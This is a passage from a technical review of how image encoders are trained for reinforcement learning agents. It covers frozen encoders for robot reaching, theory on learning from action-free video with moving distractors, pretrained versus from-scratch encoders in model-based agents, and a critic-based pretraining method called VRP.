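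The encoders were trained on cubes in eight colours, but the policies were trained on only four of those. The easier test used a cube in one of the other four colours, which only the encoder had been trained on. The harder test used a cube in a colour that neither had been trained on.

On the training colours, all the reaching policies did almost perfectly, and nearly all the pushing policies learned the task. When a sphere in a training colour replaced the cube in the reaching task, every tested policy brought the finger to within 5 cm of it on average. When the sphere's colour was also new to the encoder, almost 70% of the policies still did so.

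Some policies worked on the real robot without further training. Dittadi and colleagues chose 50 reaching policies whose encoders had scored well on labelled real images and tested them with green and blue cubes. About 80% placed the finger within 5 cm of the cube. This figure does not describe a typical encoder, because the encoders were selected for their high scores.

### What predicted generalisation

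With so many encoders, Dittadi and colleagues could check which measurable properties correlated with good policies. The most useful measure was how accurately a small network could predict the seven factors from the code on images with new cube colours, after training on images with other colours. If the network still locates a cube in a new colour, the encoder has placed that image near images of familiar cubes in the same position.

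The table gives rank correlations with the reward of fully trained reaching policies. Each range covers the sets with and without the weight penalty.

| Property of the encoder | Colours new to the policy only | Colours new to the encoder too |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the autoencoder's own objective | 0.37 to 0.43 | −0.03 |
| Reading accuracy on familiar colours | 0.32 to 0.34 | −0.17 to −0.11 |
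| Disentanglement (one common measure) | 0.12 to 0.13 | −0.03 to −0.01 |
| Reading accuracy on colours new to the encoder | 0.03 to 0.13 | 0.80 to 0.89 |

The reading test on new colours predicted very well how an encoder's policies would perform on colours the encoder had not been trained on, mostly through the test's results for the cube's position and rotation. The encoder's performance on familiar images did not predict this. The test needs only a few labelled images, and training the reaching policies took about 1,000 times as much computation as training the reading network.

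Disentanglement did not help by itself. Its weak correlation with generalisation in the easier test disappeared once Dittadi and colleagues compared encoders with similar reading accuracy. They suspected that nothing in ordinary training pushes a network to use a disentangled code, so they looked at the policies trained with the weight penalty, which favours using few inputs. The penalty improved generalisation, but disentanglement still did not help. It also lowered the training reward, particularly in the pushing task. Adding noise to the images while training the encoder improved results on new colours and on the real robot.

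The study has no agent that received the cube's true coordinates, so it cannot show how much the encoders reduced performance. In reaching, the reduction on training colours must be small, because the scores were almost perfect. For pushing, Dittadi and colleagues mention that Ahmed and colleagues had solved a similar task with the full true state, but they don't make a direct comparison. The cube's colour would not affect an agent with true coordinates, so any loss on a new colour comes from the encoder or from the policy's reaction to its output.

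### Learning from video when a car drives past

Videos show what leads to what, which still images cannot, and they are plentiful, but they rarely record the actions that people took. In *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning*, Misra, Saran and colleagues (2024) examine when video without actions is enough to learn a useful representation. One method they analyse trains the encoder so that a second network can predict a later frame from the encoder's output. Another, temporal contrast, trains it so that a network can tell whether a second frame follows the first or comes from another video. CURL instead compared crops of the same moment, and did so while the policy was learning.

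Suppose a robot stands at one of ten places on a circular track, and in the videos it moves one place left or right at random. Behind it, a car circles through ten positions, always moving forward by one. The code can take only ten values, enough to record the robot's position or the car's but not both. The videos don't include actions, but the last column shows what happens when actions are available and the encoder has to help predict them from two successive frames. Each entry is the lowest possible average loss, measured as squared error for contrast and negative log-probability for the other two.

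| What the code keeps | Temporal contrast | Predicting the next frame | Predicting the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's place | 0.083 | 3.00 | 0 |
| The steadily moving car | 0.045 | 2.30 | 0.69 |
| A car that jumps at random | 0.250 | 4.61 | 0.69 |

If the car jumps to a random position in every frame, its current position doesn't help predict the next frame, so keeping the robot is better under every objective. If the car moves steadily, it is more predictable than the robot, so keeping the car is better under both video objectives. The frozen code then lacks the robot's position, and a policy that acts on it can't recover that position however long it trains. When the encoder is trained with actions, keeping the car doesn't help, because the car's position doesn't show whether the robot went left or right.

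Misra and colleagues prove general versions of both outcomes. Like Song and colleagues, they assume that each image can come from only one state. For noise that is independent between frames, they also assume that the videos cover every reachable state, that the people in them do not react to the noise, and that any two states lead to distinguishable futures. Frame prediction then recovers the states up to renaming. For any state, the probability of a wrong code is at most

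4S³H²/(η²β) × √(log(M/δ)/n),

where S is the number of states, H the length of an episode, η the smallest share of the videos at any reachable state, β the smallest difference between the futures of two states, M the number of candidate pairs of encoder and predictor, and n the number of videos. The result holds with probability 1 − δ. Temporal contrast has the same guarantee with its own β, which is never larger, although the yes-or-no question it answers usually needs a simpler network.

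Quadrupling the number of videos halves the bound, but its absolute size is not a practical guide. With 10 states, 10 steps, η = 0.1 and β = 0.5, the first factor is 80 million, so the bound stays above 1 until n exceeds 10¹⁵. More usefully, the number of episodes the agent later needs does not grow with the number of candidate encoders, because the encoder has already been chosen using the videos.

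Misra and colleagues' negative result applies when backgrounds persist from frame to frame. They prove that for any method that learns from video alone and produces a frozen code with at most 2^(1/(4ε) − 1) values, there is an environment in which the final policy falls more than ε short of the best one, however many videos or practice episodes are used. For ε = 0.01, this covers codes with up to about 17 million values. An agent that doesn't depend on the frozen code can learn the same environments efficiently.

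They illustrate the reason with a screen that shows many identical mazes, only one of which the agent controls. Videos without actions don't show which maze that is, so a safe code must describe them all. With nine mazes of 25 cells each, the code needs 25⁹, or about 4 trillion, distinct values instead of 25. This is a worst case, and a large enough code or further training of the encoder avoids it. The argument also applies only to things that do not affect the agent, whereas the car is part of the state if the robot has to cross the road.

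Misra and colleagues tested the methods on a grid world and two first-person shooting games, with ten coloured diamonds drawn over the image. Without the diamonds, frame prediction and temporal contrast both produced codes that an agent could learn from. In the grid world, frame prediction also worked when the diamonds moved to new random places in every frame. When the diamonds moved along fixed paths, temporal contrast failed completely. Frame prediction still worked, but much less well in the grid world, and it got worse as the diamonds became larger or more numerous. Images decoded from the contrastive codes showed the diamonds but lacked parts of the scene that mattered. ACRO, which learns to predict actions from pairs of frames, did best on all the tasks.

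Autoencoders worked in the shooting games but not in the grid world, and they have no known comparable guarantee. The task was easier for Dittadi and colleagues' encoders than for any of these, because nothing irrelevant moved behind the finger.

### Large image encoders against training from scratch

Large encoders trained on millions of photographs might avoid these problems because the photographs are so varied. *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schneider, Krug and colleagues, 2024) tested this by putting frozen encoders into DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, two agents that learn a model of their environment. The encoders included DINOv2; CLIP, which learns to match images with captions; and VC-1, which was built for robot control. The ten tasks came from a robot-arm simulator, a three-dimensional world of rooms, and DeepMind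 Control.

In most cases, agents that trained their own encoder from scratch learned at least as fast as agents with pretrained encoders. They also did better on average with colours, sizes and arrangements held out from training. The gap was clearest in DeepMind Control. Even autoencoders pretrained on images from the same tasks did worse than encoders trained from scratch, so unfamiliar images cannot fully explain the gap.

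Schneider and colleagues looked for the cause in a pendulum swing-up task. Agents that predicted rewards less accurately tended to perform worse (a correlation of −0.66), while errors in predicted transitions were only weakly correlated with performance (−0.22, which could easily be chance). In two-dimensional plots of the agents' internal states, agents trained from scratch grouped states with similar rewards, while many of those with frozen encoders mixed high-reward and low-reward states together.

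These tests held out 20% of the variations and trained on the other 80%, so when an encoder was trained from scratch, its training data already included many colours and sizes. Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025), in *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested changes in features that had never varied in training. They used DreamerV3 with DINOv2 or CLIP, either frozen, fully trainable, or with only the last quarter of the layers trainable. The two tasks were picking up household objects with a robot arm and driving a car along a motorway.

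With new objects in new positions, the encoder trained from scratch still did best, and performance fell by an average of only 4.7% across all agents. New textures and weather reversed the result. The table shows how far performance fell from its level in training conditions. A drop of 100% means the agent did no better than acting at random.

| Change | From scratch | Pre-trained encoder with the smallest drop |
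|---|---|---|
| Darker wood on the table | 106% | 28% (DINOv2, last quarter trained) |
| Clouds, fog or rain | 79% | 6% (DINOv2, frozen) |
| Night with fog or heavy rain | 87% | 33% (DINOv2, frozen) |

With fully trainable encoders, performance collapsed under the new table texture and the worst weather, much as it did with encoders trained from scratch. The fully trainable encoders had also lost most of their ability to classify ordinary photographs. Across agents, this ability correlated strongly with performance under the hardest changes (0.86 for the arm and 0.92 for driving), while performance in training did not predict how well agents handled those changes. In plots of the arm agents' internal states, images with the new texture overlapped with familiar ones when the encoder was frozen, but formed a separate cluster when it was trained from scratch.

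The two studies are compatible. An encoder trained on the task learns what the task requires over the range of images it sees but responds arbitrarily to new textures, whereas one trained on photographs already treats many textures alike. Jones and colleagues found no significant difference in learning speed between the two kinds of encoder. They used only two environments, with three runs per agent, and the pre-trained encoders were larger and received sharper images (224 pixels wide instead of 128).

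Even a robust encoder can discard information that a precise task needs. *One Phase Is Enough* (2026) trains robot policies in simulation for use on real robots and keeps the encoder frozen, partly so that it does not specialise in simulated images. The policies use a separate vector for each patch of the image, because a single summary vector was not enough for precise manipulation. Jones and colleagues gave their CLIP agents only a single summary vector, and the agent with the frozen encoder had by far the lowest return in the driving task, even in familiar weather.

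### Similar images and similar decisions

A smooth encoder gives similar images similar codes, but the agent needs states with similar codes to have similar values or require similar actions. Smoothness does not guarantee this. In the jumping task, some successive frames looked similar but required different actions. Many of the frozen encoders in the pendulum task also gave similar codes to states with different rewards.

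Hung, Dong and colleagues compared several kinds of neighbourhood more directly in *Vision Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They started robot-arm agents with different encoders and kept training the encoders, so a poor one could still improve. Besides DINOv2, they tested encoders trained on demonstrations of the task, either by imitating the actions or by temporal contrast.

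Their own method, VRP, instead trains the encoder through a critic before the agent starts to practise. Temporal-difference learning alone worked poorly because the robot's joint readings already reveal how far a successful demonstration has progressed, so the critic could ignore the camera. When they swapped in the joint readings from another moment, the critic's value moved 90% of the way to that moment's value. Swapping the image moved it only 9%. They therefore added the loss

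log Σ_a exp Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) over good actions,

where the first term covers all actions and the good ones come from the demonstrations and from a policy that imitates them. The loss is low only when good actions have higher values than the rest. To rank actions this way, the critic has to know where the object is relative to the gripper. With this loss, the image's share rose to 53% and that of the joint readings fell to 35%.

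The table gives the average success rate on three tasks after training with PPO. The last column shows how well a linear function of the initial encoder's output predicts the object's angle relative to the gripper in one of those tasks (1 is perfect).

| Starting encoder | Success rate | Accuracy for the angle (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 86.4% | 0.45 |
| Temporal contrast | 89.6% | 0.60 |
| DINOv2 | 90.6% | 0.60 |
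| Imitation | 94.0% | 0.50 |
| VRP | 96.8% | 0.81 |

These averages come from three runs, and the random encoder's low score is mostly due to one task on which its results varied widely. Imitation also did well despite its low accuracy for the angle, so that accuracy does not fully explain performance. In a second comparison, on 18 tasks with EXPO, an algorithm that reuses past experience, DINOv2, imitation and temporal contrast did about as well as a random encoder or worse. VRP raised the success rate from 90.6% to 97.8% on the three tasks above and from 79.1% to 90.5% on the 15 others, and it needed about half as many steps to reach the same success rates.

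Plots of the embeddings fit this result. DINOv2 formed clusters that did not follow the stages of the task. Temporal contrast arranged the frames of each demonstration along a line but kept the demonstrations separate, so frames from the same stage of different demonstrations were far apart. Its embedding was smooth in time, but an agent could not easily transfer what it learned from one demonstration to another. VRP grouped frames from the same stage across demonstrations.

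With EXPO, Hung and colleagues transferred both the encoder and the critic's first layer, which combines the image with the joint readings and the action. When they transferred the encoder alone, success fell to 91%, the same as with a random start, so VRP's gain with EXPO depended on that layer too. PPO's critic has no such layer for actions, so the improvement with PPO came from the encoder.

VRP also loses the main advantage of training an encoder in advance, because each task needs its own encoder and successful demonstrations. Hung and colleagues varied object positions but did not test new textures or lighting, where DINOv2 helped most in Jones and colleagues' experiments.
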